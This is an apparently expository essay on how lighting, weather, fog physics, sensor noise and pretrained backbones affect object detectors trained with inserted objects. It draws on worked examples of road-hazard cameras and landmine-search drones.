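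Missing training images don't explain the whole loss. Rain at night hides detail from any camera, so a detector trained on rainy nights would probably still score lower there than on clear days. *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection* (2021) gives a rough idea of how much of the loss better data could recover. It trained a detector on labelled clear-day images and unlabelled rainy ones, which raised mAP from 28.3 to 37.8 in rain at dusk and from 16.3 to 23.7 in rain at night. The evaluation seems to have used the same rainy images that were available without labels in training, which would inflate the result. The training method also mattered, since a competing method using the same images scored 13.1 at night, below the 16.3 reached without any rainy images.

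### How the benchmark was assembled

The five test sets differ in more than light and weather. In *FOUND*, Wang, Deng and colleagues (2025) list the sources as BDD-100K (a collection of 100,000 driving videos), Cityscapes, Foggy Cityscapes and the Adverse-Weather collection. They note that some of the rainy and foggy images were rendered or synthesized.

The benchmark's rainy images appear to come from the 2021 experiment in *Vector-Decomposed Disentanglement for Domain-Invariant Object Detection*, which selected 27,708 clear-day images from BDD-100K, 3,501 of rain at dusk and 2,494 of rain at night. All three counts match the benchmark. The rainy images were also rendered "to enlarge the gap" between training and test conditions, so the low scores in rain partly reflect a deliberate choice to make the test harder and may overstate the loss in ordinary rain.

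The loss of 19 to 23 points in fog combines the effects of fog, the way a program computed it, and unfamiliar streets and cameras. Foggy Cityscapes consists of Cityscapes photographs with computed fog. *Implicit Non-Causal Factors are Out via Dataset Splitting* (2026) describes this fog as the output of a physical model that uses the distance to each point in the scene. If the benchmark includes all 3,475 Foggy Cityscapes images, they make up most of its 3,775 foggy pictures. The original photographs show streets in 50 cities, while the training images come from BDD-100K.

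The loss of 12 to 16 points on clear nights is the figure least affected by how the benchmark was built. Wang and colleagues mention rendering only for rain and fog, so the night images should be ordinary photographs, though day and night footage may still show different streets and traffic.

Cityscapes-C, another benchmark, applies 15 computed disturbances to the Cityscapes photographs, so each altered picture shows the same street as an unaltered one. *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Faster R-CNN, an older detector, has an mAP of 42.2 on the unaltered pictures, 32.0 with changed brightness, 29.8 in fog, 12.3 with frost and 2.2 in snow. *GIFT* (2026) gives the same scores but describes them as averages over five levels of severity, whereas Li and colleagues label them as the most severe level.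 Either way, the detector loses accuracy even though the place is the same, but computed snow may be harder or easier than real snow.

The evidence supports the premise that detectors lose accuracy when conditions change, both for real changes of light and for simulated changes of weather. It is not a direct test of insertion, because the benchmark covers common road users, which have many real examples in the training set. We can't tell from these scores whether a detector that learned ladders from inserted copies would lose more or less accuracy on them at night than on cars.

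### Adding backgrounds from the place of use

The developers can add to the pool, since pictures of an empty road are easy to collect. The road camera can record the same carriageway for a year, and the developers can insert ladders into frames from every hour and season. If they add 100 foggy frames to the pool of 1,000 images and insert a ladder into each, the number of ladder images in fog rises from 0 to 100.

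Inserting ladders into new photographs taken in fog is a good plan, but only the photographs widen the range of conditions in the training data. Insertion just makes them useful for ladders. Fog also has to occur before the detector goes into service, and the inserted ladders still need haze in front of them. Frames from a busy road need labels for any cars and trucks that the detector is also supposed to find.

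A drone can photograph a suspected minefield before the search, but a more serious obstacle is that nobody can guarantee the pictures contain no unlabelled mines. Pictures of nearby land known to be safe avoid this problem, provided that the soil and vegetation are similar.

Wildlife cameras show how much the choice of background can matter. Each camera is fixed and photographs nearly the same background every time, and models that identify animals perform much worse on pictures from new cameras. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, using images from 243 training cameras. Their models had to name the species in each picture but not draw a box around the animal.

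The method cuts out an animal and pastes it onto a background from another training camera, chosen at random from those that also recorded the species. This raised the best score on cameras outside the training set from 33.3 to 36.5 per cent, without using any pictures from their locations.

To explain the improvement, Gao and colleagues divide what a picture contains into four kinds of feature:

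- the animal itself, which helps to identify the species and does not depend on the camera;
- noise, such as the direction the animal faces, which has nothing to do with either;
- the habitat, which differs between cameras and helps to identify the species everywhere;
- accidental details of the location, such as whether there are two trees or three, which differ between cameras and say nothing reliable about the species.

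With few cameras, the accidental details can look informative. Suppose there are only two cameras, one in a savanna with three trees in view and one in a forest clearing with two. The number of trees then perfectly predicts the habitat, and therefore which animals are likely. More pictures from the same two cameras would not break this link, but pasting elephants onto backgrounds from several savannas would, because the number of trees would vary while the habitat stayed the same.

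Gao and colleagues make this precise in a linear model,

y = β_obj · x_obj + β_robust · μ_robust + noise.

Here y is the quantity to predict, x_obj describes the animal and μ_robust describes the camera's habitat. The accidental details do not appear in the formula, so an ideal model would give them no weight. A model gives them some weight anyway when it is trained on fewer cameras than there are dimensions in the features that vary between cameras. Randomising the accidental details reduces the number of dimensions the cameras have to cover, so fewer cameras are enough.

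The analysis also shows why pasting animals onto arbitrary backgrounds can harm the model. Doing so would randomise the habitat along with the trees, so the model would lose information it needs when an animal is blurred or half hidden. For example, a model that recognises a Guatemalan forest can rule out African elephants.

These results qualify the claim that insertion cannot close an environmental gap. Insertion can narrow the gap by breaking accidental links between an object and the places where people photographed it. But the linear model assumes that training and test cameras are random draws from the same population, so a new camera brings a new mixture of familiar kinds of feature. Fog is an unfamiliar kind of feature if the training pool has no foggy images. Randomising the backgrounds of the 1,000 road images would make the detector depend less on particular lamp posts and lane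 markings, but the detector would still have no foggy image to learn from.

### Can a detector recombine what it has learned?

Someone could also object that the training set need not contain every combination of object and condition. A detector trained on ladders by day, and on cars by day and night, might learn separately what ladders look like and how darkness changes a picture, and so find a ladder at night without having seen one in training. If so, the zero count for ladders at night in the example would matter less than it seems.

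The strength of the link between the two factors affects how well this works. Li and colleagues tested this with colour. They built four training sets from images of buses and trucks, in which the probability that a truck was white was 75, 80, 85 or 90 per cent. As the share of white trucks rose from 75 to 90 per cent, accuracy for trucks increased by 4.2 per cent on test images with the same bias, but AP fell by 21 per cent on test images without the added bias. All four sets included trucks of other colours, so the detector had the examples it needed to separate shape from colour, but it increasingly used colour as a shortcut.

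In the pool of 1,000 images, ladders and daylight are perfectly linked at the start, a stronger link than in any of these four sets. A developer should therefore not count on the detector to separate the two unaided. Insertion is a suitable remedy because it supplies the missing combination, ladders without daylight, from parts already in the pool, although it may combine them poorly.

Recombination is less likely to help with fog. That pool contains no objects in fog, so the detector cannot learn how fog changes the appearance of any object. If the pool included foggy pictures of cars, the detector could in principle apply what it learned from them to ladders.

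Conditions can also interact, so learning each one separately may not prepare a detector for the combination. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, RF-DETR-L lost 12.2 points on clear nights and 16.0 in rain at dusk, a total of 28.2, but it lost 35.1 in rain at night. For all nine detectors, the loss in rain at night exceeded the sum of the other two, even though the dusk images were already short of light. Headlamp reflections on a wet road appear only when it is both dark and wet. The comparison is only rough, because mAP need not fall in equal steps, the rain is partly rendered, and none of the detectors had trained on night or rain. It does suggest that developers should include rainy nights rather than rely on dry nights and rainy days.

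### Large pretrained models

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that most detectors start from a network that someone else has already trained on a large, general collection of images. If that collection includes night and fog, those conditions are not entirely new to the network, even when they are missing from the developer's pool. Counting only the developer's own images then underestimates the network's exposure to them.

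DINOv2, one such network, learned from a very large collection of unlabeled photographs, some of which almost certainly show streets at night. Li and colleagues used it as the backbone of a detector, the part that turns an image into features, and kept its parameters frozen while they trained the rest on clear-day images. They also developed Cauvis, a method that adds small trainable modules to the frozen network. *GIFT* reports results for another way to adapt DINOv2. All the scores below come from detectors trained on the same clear-day images.

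| Detector | Clear day | Clear night | Fog | Dusk rain | Night rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without DINOv2 | 54.5 | 37.4 | 35.2 | 29.8 | 14.1 |
| Frozen DINOv2 | 66.9 | 54.8 | 50.5 | 57.0 | 42.1 |
| Cauvis | 73.7 | 61.2 | 56.5 | 64.6 | 47.6 |
| GIFT | 76.0 | 63.3 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 49.9 |

The frozen DINOv2 backbone improved every score. It helped most where the original detector was weakest, tripling the score in rain at night. With DINOv2, the detector did slightly better on clear nights than the original had on clear days. If a developer's training images are all from clear days, changing the backbone may well help more than inserting any number of objects.

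The gaps between conditions narrowed but did not disappear. Compared with clear days, the loss shrank from 40.4 points to 24.8 in rain at night, from 24.7 to 9.9 in rain at dusk, from 17.1 to 12.1 on clear nights, and only from 19.3 to 16.4 in fog. The small improvement in fog may be related to the unfamiliar streets in those pictures.

Further adaptation on clear-day images hardly changed the gaps between conditions. GIFT scored 8 to 9 points above the frozen network in all five conditions, so the loss in rain at night was 26.1 points, about as large as before. The adaptation improved the detector overall, but the detector evidently could learn little specific to rain or darkness from clear-day images.

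Results on Cityscapes-C more clearly separate the pretrained network's effect under the training conditions from its effect outside them. With Faster R-CNN, frozen DINOv2 raised mAP on the unaltered photographs only from 42.2 to 44.0, but it nearly doubled the average over the 15 disturbances, from 15.4 to 29.3, and raised the score in snow from 2.2 to 25.2.

Not every large model has this effect. Li and colleagues also tested EVA02 and SAM, a model trained to outline objects, in a separate comparison where frozen DINOv2 scored somewhat higher than in the table. SAM scored close to DINOv2 on clear days (69.7 versus 71.2) but much lower in rain at night (28.8 versus 42.6). EVA02 scored 63.0 and 27.3 in the same conditions. A developer therefore has to measure the benefit of a pretrained model in each condition and cannot infer it from the model's size or clear-day score.

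Careless adaptation can also undo some of the benefit. GIFT argues that unrestricted training on one condition distorts the relations between features that the network learned earlier. Its method multiplies the pretrained weights by a series of reflections, each of the form H = I − 2vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector. These reflections preserve the lengths of the weight vectors and the angles between them. The method then scales individual channels to suit the new task. It adds less than 1 per cent to the number of trainable parameters. Averaged over the four unfamiliar conditions, the frozen network scored 54.1, scaling alone 56.9, reflections alone 58.6, and the full method 59.4.

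Large networks are slow, however. The GIFT detector processed about five images per second in a test. That might be enough to spot a ladder on a road, but it is a tight limit for a drone that has to analyse its pictures in flight. Zhang and colleagues looked for ways to improve a small detector without adding computation when it runs. They added six existing augmentation methods to RF-DETR-L, one at a time. These methods alter the training images or the network's internal features without using any pictures of the new conditions. In rain at night, they raised the score from 33.5 to between 34.1 and 37.6. In fog, the best added 1.7 points and the worst took away 0.1. One of the methods, ABA, lowered the fog score of another detector, DEIMv2-L, from 43.4 to 40.1.

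Zhang and colleagues found that the detector relied on a few small details, so their method trains it to base each detection on several parts of an object. With this training, the detector scored 39.0 in rain at night, and the share of objects it missed there fell from 26.7 to 21.6 per cent. This is a useful improvement that requires no extra computation in use, but the score is still almost 30 points below the 68.9 that the same detector achieved on clear days.

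Pretraining is less reliable for rare objects. A general collection of photographs will include many cars at night and some ladders, but probably very few scatterable mines at dusk. The benchmark's seven classes are all common, so the scores in the table are probably optimistic for the mine-search drone. Its developers can combine a pretrained backbone with inserted mines, but they would still need pictures of real or replica mines at dusk to measure how much of the gap remains.

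## Time of day

Even when a fixed camera films the same road, the height, direction, colour and strength of the light change with the hour. Weak light also requires longer exposures and leaves more noise in the picture. On the driving benchmark, Zhang and colleagues' nine detectors scored 12 to 16 mAP points lower on clear nights than on clear days. To train a detector for the night, a developer needs photographed or computer-generated night backgrounds and inserted objects that match them.

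### Sun height and shadows

On level ground, an object of height h casts a shadow of length

L = h / tan(α),

where α is the angle of the sun above the horizon. An object 10 cm tall casts a 5.8 cm shadow with the sun at 60 degrees and a 57 cm shadow at 10 degrees. From a drone, the same mine has a short dark rim around midday and a long dark streak beside it in the evening. The streak may be easier to see than the mine, but a detector trained on midday pictures has had no chance to learn that. Nearby plants cast longer shadows too. With the sun at 10 degrees, grass 30 cm tall shades the ground up to 1.7 metres away, so a mine that lay in full sun at noon may be in shadow by evening.

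The sun's height depends on the date and the latitude as well as the hour:

sin α = sin φ · sin δ + cos φ · cos δ · cos H.

Here φ is the latitude, δ is the sun's angle north or south of the equator (between −23.4 and 23.4 degrees over the year), and H is 15 degrees for every hour before or after solar noon. At 50 degrees north, the noon sun is 63 degrees above the horizon in midsummer and 17 degrees in midwinter. Noon pictures from June therefore lack the long shadows of noon in December. Shadows there also change direction during the day, pointing roughly west in the morning, north at noon and east in the evening.

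A low sun gives weaker light, partly because its beam spreads over more ground. The light per square metre is proportional to sin α, where α is the sun's angle above the horizon, and sin α is five times as large at 60 degrees as at 10. The beam also passes through more air, which scatters blue light out of it and leaves it redder. Shaded ground gets most of its light from the sky and looks bluish.

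Gallagher and Oughton measured the light at their Kansas test site when they collected AMLID, their set of aerial mine images. They recorded 83,600 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface) at noon in May and 3,716 lux after sunrise in January, so the light varied by a factor of about 22 even within daylight hours.

### Lamps

The sun lights a whole road about equally, whereas a lamp mainly lights what is near it. Light from a small lamp weakens with the square of the distance, so a ladder 40 metres ahead of a car gets a quarter of the headlamp light it would get at 20 metres. Lamps also differ in colour. Sodium street lamps are orange, and LED lamps are usually white.

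Headlamps sit low, so even flat objects cast long shadows. For a lamp at height H and distance d from an object of height h, the shadow's length is h·d / (H − h). An 8 cm thick ladder lying on the road 30 metres ahead of a headlamp mounted at 65 cm casts a shadow about 4.2 metres long. Daytime pictures of the same ladder do not show this kind of shadow, which points away from the car and shortens as the car approaches.

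### Exposure, blur and noise

A camera can make up for weak light by opening its aperture, exposing for longer or raising its gain, which multiplies the sensor's signal.

Longer exposures blur anything that moves relative to the camera. A car at 25 metres per second travels 2.5 cm during an exposure of 1/1000 of a second and 50 cm during one of 1/50. A ladder lying on the road stays sharp because the camera is fixed. A drone flying at 5 metres per second covers 10 cm in 1/50 of a second, which is enough to blur a small mine by its own width.

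Noise has two main sources. Light arrives as photons, which the sensor turns into electrons, and their arrival is random. If a pixel collects N electrons on average, the count varies from one exposure to the next by about √N, which is the shot noise. The circuits that read the sensor add read noise of r electrons. The signal-to-noise ratio is then

SNR = N / √(N + r²).

With r = 5, a pixel that collects 10,000 electrons has a signal-to-noise ratio of 100, and one that collects 100 electrons has a ratio of about 9. Raising the gain doesn't improve the ratio, because it multiplies both the signal and this noise by the same factor.

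Darkening a day picture a hundredfold gives the wrong result because it divides the noise by 100 as well:

| Image | Signal (electrons) | Noise (electrons) | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day exposure | 10,000 | 100 | 100 |
| Day exposure divided by 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| Real exposure with a hundredth of the light | 100 | 11.2 | 8.9 |

The darkened picture has the right brightness but less than a tenth of the noise it should have.

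### A daytime object in a night photograph

Suppose the road camera's developers have real night frames and paste in a ladder that they photographed by day. In the day picture, the ladder has a pixel value of 200 and the asphalt 80. In the night frame, the asphalt has a value of 20. Cameras store pixel values roughly as the amount of light raised to the power 1/2.2, so equal ratios between pixel values mean equal ratios of light. The ladder's value was 2.5 times the asphalt's by day, so it should be 50 in the night frame. The pasted ladder keeps its value of 200, which means it appears to reflect (200/50)^2.2, or about 21, times as much light as it should.

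Dimming the ladder to 50 corrects little besides its overall brightness. The tops of its rungs are still the brightest part because the sky lit them from above, whereas headlamps would light the side facing the traffic. The ladder also looks white under an orange street lamp, casts no shadow, and is smooth in a grainy picture. A detector can learn to rely on that smoothness, as it can on pasted edges, but this won't help it find real ladders at night, which are as grainy as the road.

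Other objects have their own faults. A car from a daytime image usually has its lights off, although the lights may be the only clearly visible part of a real car at night.

### Relighting inserted objects

To relight an object, a developer needs to know how the scene in the background photograph was lit. By day, the developer can calculate the sun's position from the time and place, and a shadow can confirm it. If a 1-metre post casts a 1.7-metre shadow, the sun is about 30 degrees above the horizon. The developer can't calculate cloud cover from the time and place. At night, the developer has to work out the position, colour and strength of every lamp that noticeably affects the lighting.

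Estimating light from a picture is unreliable, because dark paint and shade can look alike. A physically based renderer also needs the object's material, including its colour, roughness and shininess. *R3D2* (Ljungbergh, Taveira and colleagues, 2025) notes that recordings of driving scenes rarely provide this information, and that attempts to recover it from a few incomplete views are prone to error.

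R3D2 learns what inserted objects should look like without estimating lamps or materials. To get training examples, the researchers built 3D reconstructions of about 300 driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset. They removed the road users, which also removed the shadows of the moving ones, and put computer-generated 3D models of the same road users in the same positions. A rendering of this altered scene shows vehicles with about the right shape but mismatched lighting and no proper shadows. The original photograph shows how the scene should look. A diffusion model trained on these pairs learned to turn the rendering into the photograph in a single step. It changes the object and its surroundings together, so it can add a reflection to a car's bodywork and a shadow to the road.

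The team measured realism with the Fréchet inception distance, which is lower when the statistics of two sets of images are more alike. In crops around the inserted road users, R3D2 reduced the distance from 30.0 to 10.6. The distance fell from 79.7 to 16.5 for objects from a different driving dataset, and from 66.2 to 15.9 for objects generated from a text description. The model processes about 13 full-HD images per second on a consumer graphics card.

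Other tools did worse in the team's trials. IC-Light, a model for relighting objects, cannot add a shadow to the scene and struggled to relight the inserted vehicles. GPT-4o produced convincing lighting but changed the shape and content of the scene, which would make the existing labels wrong.

R3D2 can cause label errors too. The generated models did not line up perfectly with the real vehicles, and R3D2 sometimes learned to reproduce the mismatch by shifting or reshaping an object. A developer should therefore check the bounding boxes after relighting. Ljungbergh and colleagues designed R3D2 for simulation, and their main results measure how realistic the images look. The results pool all the scenes, and the researchers don't test whether a detector trained on the images finds more objects, by day or by night. The examples also come from ordinary traffic, so R3D2 may find a ladder flat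 on the road harder to handle than another car.

### Computing a night image from a day image

If there are no night backgrounds, a developer can compute them by following the path of light through the camera:

1. Recover linear sensor values, which are proportional to the light.
2. Multiply them by a factor k to reduce the light, for example k = 0.01.
3. Add the light of street lamps, headlamps and lit windows.
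4. Add shot noise and read noise.
5. Process the result as the camera would, including gain, colour correction, brightness curve and compression.

Linear values are necessary because stored values distort proportions. Halving every value in a finished picture leaves only about 22 per cent of the light. With a raw file, which holds the sensor's readings before processing, the conversion is simple. Pais, Faccio and colleagues (2026), in *Making the Discrete Continuous*, describe a reading as

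y = g·x + b + ε,

where x is the number of electrons, g the gain, b a fixed offset and ε the read noise. Subtracting b and dividing by g gives an estimate of x. With an ordinary JPEG, the developer has to approximate the camera's processing in reverse, and cannot recover detail in areas that were already pure white.

Adding lamps takes the most work. A small lamp of intensity I adds light of I · cos θ / d² to a surface at distance d, where θ is the angle between the incoming light and a line perpendicular to the surface. The developer therefore needs the shape of the scene as well as the picture. The developer must also remove the sun's shadows, or the night image will show sharp noon shadows on a moonless road.

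Lamps have to come before noise because their light also arrives as random photons. The right amount of noise to add follows from the variance, which is the square of the noise. The scaled picture already contains a variance of k²(N + r²), and a real exposure would have kN + r². The difference is

k(1 − k)·N + (1 − k²)·r².

For k = 0.01, N = 10,000 and r = 5, the variance to add is 124, so the developer adds noise with a standard deviation of about 11 electrons. The developer should also insert a synthetic ladder before this step, so that it gets the same kind of noise as the road.

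Converting a daytime image to night leaves its bounding boxes valid because nothing in the scene moves, although some may now surround objects too dark to see. In *Day-to-Night Image Synthesis for Training Nighttime Neural ISPs*, Punnappurath, Abuolaim and colleagues (2022) converted daytime raw images into matching pairs of clean and noisy night images to train the software that turns a phone's raw data into finished pictures. Generative models can also turn day into night without explicitly modeling the physics.

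### Simple darkening, realistic noise and real darkness

Pais and colleagues tested whether a detector trained on raw images responds to simulated darkness as it does to real darkness, measuring how well it found people. In each of three runs, they paired 500 people photographed in normal light with people of similar size photographed in low light, then darkened each normal-light picture until the person had as few electrons per pixel as their low-light match.

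| Test images | mAP |
|---|---|
| Darkened, no added noise, original gain | 0.26 |
| Darkened, no added noise, gain matched to the real dark image | 0.33 |
| Darkened with realistic noise, gain matched | 0.31 |
| Real low light | 0.30 |

The detector scored slightly higher on clean darkened images than on real dark ones, and adding noise narrowed the gap. The difference between 0.33 and 0.31 is small, however, given that runs varied by 0.01 to 0.02. Even with realistic noise, AP at a strict IoU threshold of 0.75 was higher on the computed images (0.29) than on the real ones (0.24). Pais and colleagues suggest that people may draw less accurate boxes in dark pictures, whereas the computed images keep boxes drawn in good light.

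Gain affected detection more than noise did. In another test, the team darkened images of 500 brightly lit people step by step. At about 11 electrons per pixel, mAP was 0.06 with the original gain but 0.24 when they raised the gain to compensate. Since gain adds no information, the detector was evidently sensitive to brightness itself. A developer who darkens pictures without imitating the camera's automatic gain may therefore produce night images unlike any the camera would record.

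These tests used darkened images only for evaluation. An experiment by Lin, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a General-Purpose Zero-Shot Synthetic Low-Light Image and Video Pipeline*, is more useful on training. They darkened COCO's everyday photographs, added noise in four ways, and trained a small detector, YOLOv11n, on each version. They then tested all four detectors on real low-light recordings made at a very high gain.

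| Noise in the training images | AP averaged over IoU 0.5 to 0.95 | AP at IoU 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise of equal strength everywhere | 18.5 | 20.3 |
| Shot and read noise | 25.2 | 29.2 |
| Starlight, a learned noise generator | 25.3 | 28.5 |
| Lin and colleagues' method | 29.9 | 32.3 |

Replacing uniform noise with shot and read noise, which depends on brightness, raised the score by almost 7 points. Lin and colleagues' own method gained nearly 5 more. It adds rounding errors, stripes that appear at high gain and repeating patterns from electrical interference. A network sets the strength of each based on real noisy recordings. The road camera's developers could do something similar with unlabelled night frames from their own gantry.

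The test used only 16 scenes. An ordinary YOLOv11n, rather than people, produced the reference boxes from clean recordings of the same scenes, so objects that this detector missed did not count. All four training sets contained some noise, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of darkening alone. Realistic noise seems to help when the real images are very noisy. The smaller effect in Pais and colleagues' test may reflect milder noise or a detector better prepared for it.

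A network can learn to recognise night from artificially darkened day images. In *Technical Report for ICCV VCL 2023 Challenge*, Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on day images and darkened copies, and it told day from night with 94.5 per cent accuracy. But when they trained their detector further on images altered to imitate different hours and weather, its AP rose only from 47.8 to 48.1. Sending night frames to a separate detector trained on darkened images added another 0.4. Recognising that an image is dark is evidently much easier than finding a car in it. The test images came from SHIFT, a simulated driving dataset, so even these small gains may not carry over to real nights.

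Realistic camera effects can also help by day. In *Modeling Camera Effects to Improve Visual Learning from Synthetic Data*, Carlson, Skinner and colleagues (2018) added blur, noise, colour casts, colour fringes and exposure changes to rendered street scenes. With 2,975 rendered images, the effects raised the AP for cars in real daytime photographs from 54.6 to 61.9. Training on all of the roughly 21,000 images without the effects gave only 58.3. Some of the apparent lighting difference between two sets of images may therefore come from the cameras.

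Some evidence also supports including entire night scenes. *Synthetic Data for Robust Runway Detection* (2025) reports that, on real pictures of runways at night, detectors trained with synthetic images, including night ones, did far better than a detector trained only on real daytime images. The detector trained only on synthetic images scored about 14 per cent lower at night than in daytime. However, one of the training strategies gained little on average from the added night images, so much of the benefit may come from synthetic data in general.

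None of these experiments compares training on synthetic night images with training on an equally large set of real ones. *Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* (2026) sets out a suitable design. It further trains a detector, already trained on daytime images, on synthetic night images, a mixture of synthetic and real ones, or the full set of real night images. It then tests every version on the same real night images. For the road camera, this design would show how many real night frames the synthetic ones can replace.

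### Mine detection from morning to evening

Time of day affects thermal cameras too. They record the heat that surfaces give off, so they work without light, but a mine shows up only if its temperature differs from the soil's. Mines and soil warm and cool at different rates, so at certain times of day their temperatures cross and the mine almost disappears from the thermal image.

Gallagher, Oughton and Košecká (2025), in *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion*, used AMLID to study colour and thermal images together. A drone carried a colour camera and a thermal camera over the mines in January and May, after sunrise, at noon and before sunset. The team blended each colour frame with its thermal counterpart in 11 proportions, from pure colour to pure thermal. They trained three versions of the YOLO detector on each of nine sets of images. Six sets each covered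 one time of day in one month, two each covered a whole month, and one combined all the images.

The paper reports that pooled training beat training on a single season, but the size of the advantage is uncertain because its figures differ. The summary gives 1.8 to 9.6 per cent, and the conclusion gives 2 to 3 per cent. Elsewhere, the paper gives an mAP of 96.5 for pooled training, 92.4 for May alone and 84.6 for January alone, which implies gains of 4.1 and 11.9 points.

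The pooled set also had more images, 10,758 compared with 9,020 from May and 1,738 from January. Each frame appears in 11 blends, so these images come from only 978, 820 and 158 different frames respectively. The comparison with January therefore mixes the effect of variety with that of a sixfold increase in data. The comparison with May is more informative, because pooling added only 19 per cent more frames. Half the test images came from January, a season absent from the May detector's training data, so pooling should help if coverage matters. Training three detectors, one on 158 January frames, one on 158 May frames and one on 79 frames from each, would separate the effect of variety from that of quantity.

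The study doesn't establish which hour is best for flying. Late afternoon in January gave the highest average over mine types in the main comparison, but in a shorter comparison of four kinds of detector, all four did poorly in that period. The absolute scores should also be read with caution, because the overall mAP was 84.6 but the scores for the four groups of mines ranged from 19.0 to 67.5, and no ordinary average of those can reach 84.6. The study shows more clearly that anti-tank mines were much easier to find than the smaller anti-personnel mines.

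Thermal images added little. Averaged over mine types, mAP was 51.1 with pure colour, 51.2 with 10 per cent thermal and 14.5 with pure thermal. The thermal camera's lower resolution, 336 by 256 pixels compared with 1920 by 1080 for the colour camera, probably accounts for some of the difference.

All the flights took place in daylight, in generally clear weather and at one site with fairly uniform soil and vegetation. The mines lay on the surface and contained no explosive, which may alter how they hold heat. The results support collecting images at several hours and in more than one season, but they can't show how either camera would perform after dark, when a colour camera receives little light but a thermal camera still has a signal.

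## Weather and season

In clear air, light from a ladder 100 metres away reaches the camera almost unchanged. Fog, rain and falling snow scatter some of that light. Weather can also wet surfaces, cover them with snow, or leave drops on the lens. Season mainly affects surfaces, by changing the colour, height and density of plants.

| Cause | Air between object and camera | Surfaces | Lens |
|---|---|---|---|
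| Fog | a pale veil that thickens with distance | faint or missing shadows, damp ground | condensation |
| Rain | a thin veil, with streaks close to the camera | darker ground, reflections, splashes | drops |
| Snow | flakes and a veil | a white layer on the ground and on objects | flakes and meltwater |
| Season | – | leaf colour, bare branches, height of the grass | – |

A program that adds weather effects to an image should apply them in the order light travels, from the surfaces in the scene to the lens. Wet ground depends on the shape and materials of the scene, haze depends on distance from the camera, and drops on the lens depend mostly on where they sit in the frame. An object pasted in after the last step shows none of the weather around it.

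### How fog reduces contrast

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light out of its path to the camera and scatter daylight from elsewhere into that path. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, used the standard model of daytime fog to make Foggy Cityscapes:

I = J·t + A·(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd).

J is the brightness of a point in clear air, I is its brightness in the foggy picture, and A is the brightness of the fog. The transmission t is the share of the point's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d or the attenuation coefficient β increases, where β describes how thick the fog is. Visibility is the distance at which t drops to 0.05, which is 2.996/β. By definition, fog reduces visibility to less than a kilometre.

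Suppose a dark ladder with a brightness of 0.2 lies on asphalt with a brightness of 0.4, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). It is 100 metres from the camera, the fog has a brightness of 0.8, and β is 0.02 per metre, which gives a visibility of 150 metres. Then t = exp(−2) = 0.135, and the camera records

- ladder: 0.2 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.865 = 0.719;
- asphalt: 0.4 × 0.135 + 0.8 × 0.865 = 0.746.

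In fog, the contrast (difference in brightness) between the ladder and the asphalt is 0.027, whereas in clear air it would be 0.2. If developers paste a ladder from a clear day into a real foggy frame, the asphalt has a brightness of 0.746 but the ladder keeps its clear-day brightness of 0.2, so the contrast is 0.546. This is about twenty times the correct contrast in fog, and it exceeds the contrast on a clear day.

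The error grows with distance, because the true contrast shrinks in proportion to t while the background gets closer to the brightness of the fog:

| Distance (m) | t | True contrast | Contrast without haze on the ladder | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.164 | 0.273 | 1.7 |
| 25 | 0.61 | 0.121 | 0.357 | 2.9 |
| 50 | 0.37 | 0.074 | 0.453 | 6.2 |
| 100 | 0.135 | 0.027 | 0.546 | 20 |
| 150 | 0.05 | 0.010 | 0.580 | 58 |

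Leaving haze off an inserted object can also hide it. At 100 metres, a pale ladder with a brightness of 0.75 should differ from the asphalt by 0.047 with haze, but by only 0.004 if it is inserted without it.

To correct this, the developers can apply the formula to the ladder before they paste it. They can read A from the fog near the horizon and estimate β from the farthest thing still visible. If that is a lane marking 150 metres away, β is about 3/150, or 0.02. They can calculate the distance d from the ladder's position in the frame and the camera's height and tilt. The formula applies to linear values, so they first have to undo the camera's brightness curve, as when computing a night image.

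If the fog is computed too, the ladder has to go in before the fog, and its distance has to go into the depth map, which records how far away each pixel's surface is. Without that distance, the program gives the ladder the haze of whatever is behind it. A ladder leaning on a barrier 50 metres away, in front of trees 150 metres away, would get a transmission of 0.05 instead of 0.37.

Fog affects images from a low-flying drone less. When the camera points straight down from 10 metres in the same fog, t is still 0.82, so a mine keeps most of its contrast. If the camera tilts 60 degrees from the vertical, the distance to the ground along its line of sight doubles to 20 metres and t falls to 0.67.

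In the model, the fog is equally thick everywhere and the atmospheric light, A, is the same across the picture. Sakaridis and colleagues note that a constant A is generally realistic only by day. At night each lamp lights the fog around it, so a developer can't make a realistic image of a foggy night by darkening one of a foggy day.

### Copy-paste and a small detector in fog

Zamani and Abedini (2026), in *Optimizing Data Augmentation for Real-Time Small UAV Detection*, tested how object-level insertion affects a detector trained without foggy images. The detector had to find small drones, which often cover less than 1 per cent of the frame. Zamani and Abedini used YOLOv11n, which has about 2.6 million parameters and can run on cheap hardware. They trained it on the clear images of the Foggy Drone Dataset and tested it on 7,187 images to which the dataset's makers had added fog using the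 model described above.

| Augmentation of the clear training images | mAP at IoU 0.5 in fog |
|---|---|
| None | 40.5 |
| Copy-paste with varied sizes | 44.5 |
| Geometric and colour changes to the whole image | 52.6 |
| MixUp | 52.7 |
| Copy-paste with changes to the whole image | 52.9 |
| Mosaic with brightness changes | 58.7 |

MixUp overlays two partly transparent training images and keeps the bounding boxes from both. The simple form of copy-paste had the highest precision, 80.9 per cent against 79.2 for MixUp, although its mAP was 8 points lower. Higher precision and lower mAP can occur together because a detector that detects only the most obvious drones makes few false alarms but misses many targets.

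Zamani and Abedini attribute the low mAP to the familiar problem of pasted edges, which they say the detector can find in fog only on the clearest targets. This is plausible for a small network, but they didn't test it. They never varied the edges, and their only experiment with individual components concerns Mosaic and brightness on a different dataset. They also don't report recall, so even the missed drones are inferred from the other two scores.

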